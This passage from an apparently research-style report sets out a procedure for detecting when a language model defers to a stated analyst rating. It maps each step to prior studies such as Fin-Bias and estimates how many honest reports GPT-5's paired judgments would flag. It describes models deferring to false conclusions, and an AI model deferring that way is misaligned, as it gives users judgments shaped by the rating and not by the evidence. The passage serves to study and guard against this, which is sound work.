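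| 2. Have a model list the evidence for and against from this copy, with a supporting passage for each point. | Partly. Kim and Lim required supporting passages but did not compare this with asking for an overall rating. |
| 3. In a new session, have the model judge the copy with the list beside it. | Partly. Fin-Bias includes ratings made without the stated rating, but with no list of evidence. |
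| 4. In another session, have the model judge the full document. | Yes, as the ordinary condition in Fin-Bias. |
| 5. Compare the two judgments and send disagreements to a person, along with the list. | No. Researchers use the comparison to measure deference, but have not tested it as a safeguard. |

Separate sessions matter because a model that has already seen the rating could carry it over into its list of evidence. Listing the evidence first may also help the model use it, as restating the facts did for one model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

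Apart from random variation, the comparison should reveal every case where the model defers to a conclusion that step 1 has removed. It won't reveal a bias that runs through the whole document, such as an analyst's optimism. The user will need another source to detect that kind of bias.

The main drawback is the number of disagreements on honest documents. In Fin-Bias, GPT-5 agreed with the analysts on 87.4% of reports without the rating and 94.6% with it, so its two judgments must have differed on between 7% and 18% of the unaltered reports. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reports have a false rating and that GPT-5 defers on 27 of them. A person checking every disagreement would review those 27 along with about 700 to 1,800 honest reports, so fewer than 4% of the reviewed cases would involve deference to a false rating. Judging the stripped copy several times, as in the paired test, would at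 least show which disagreements may be random variation.
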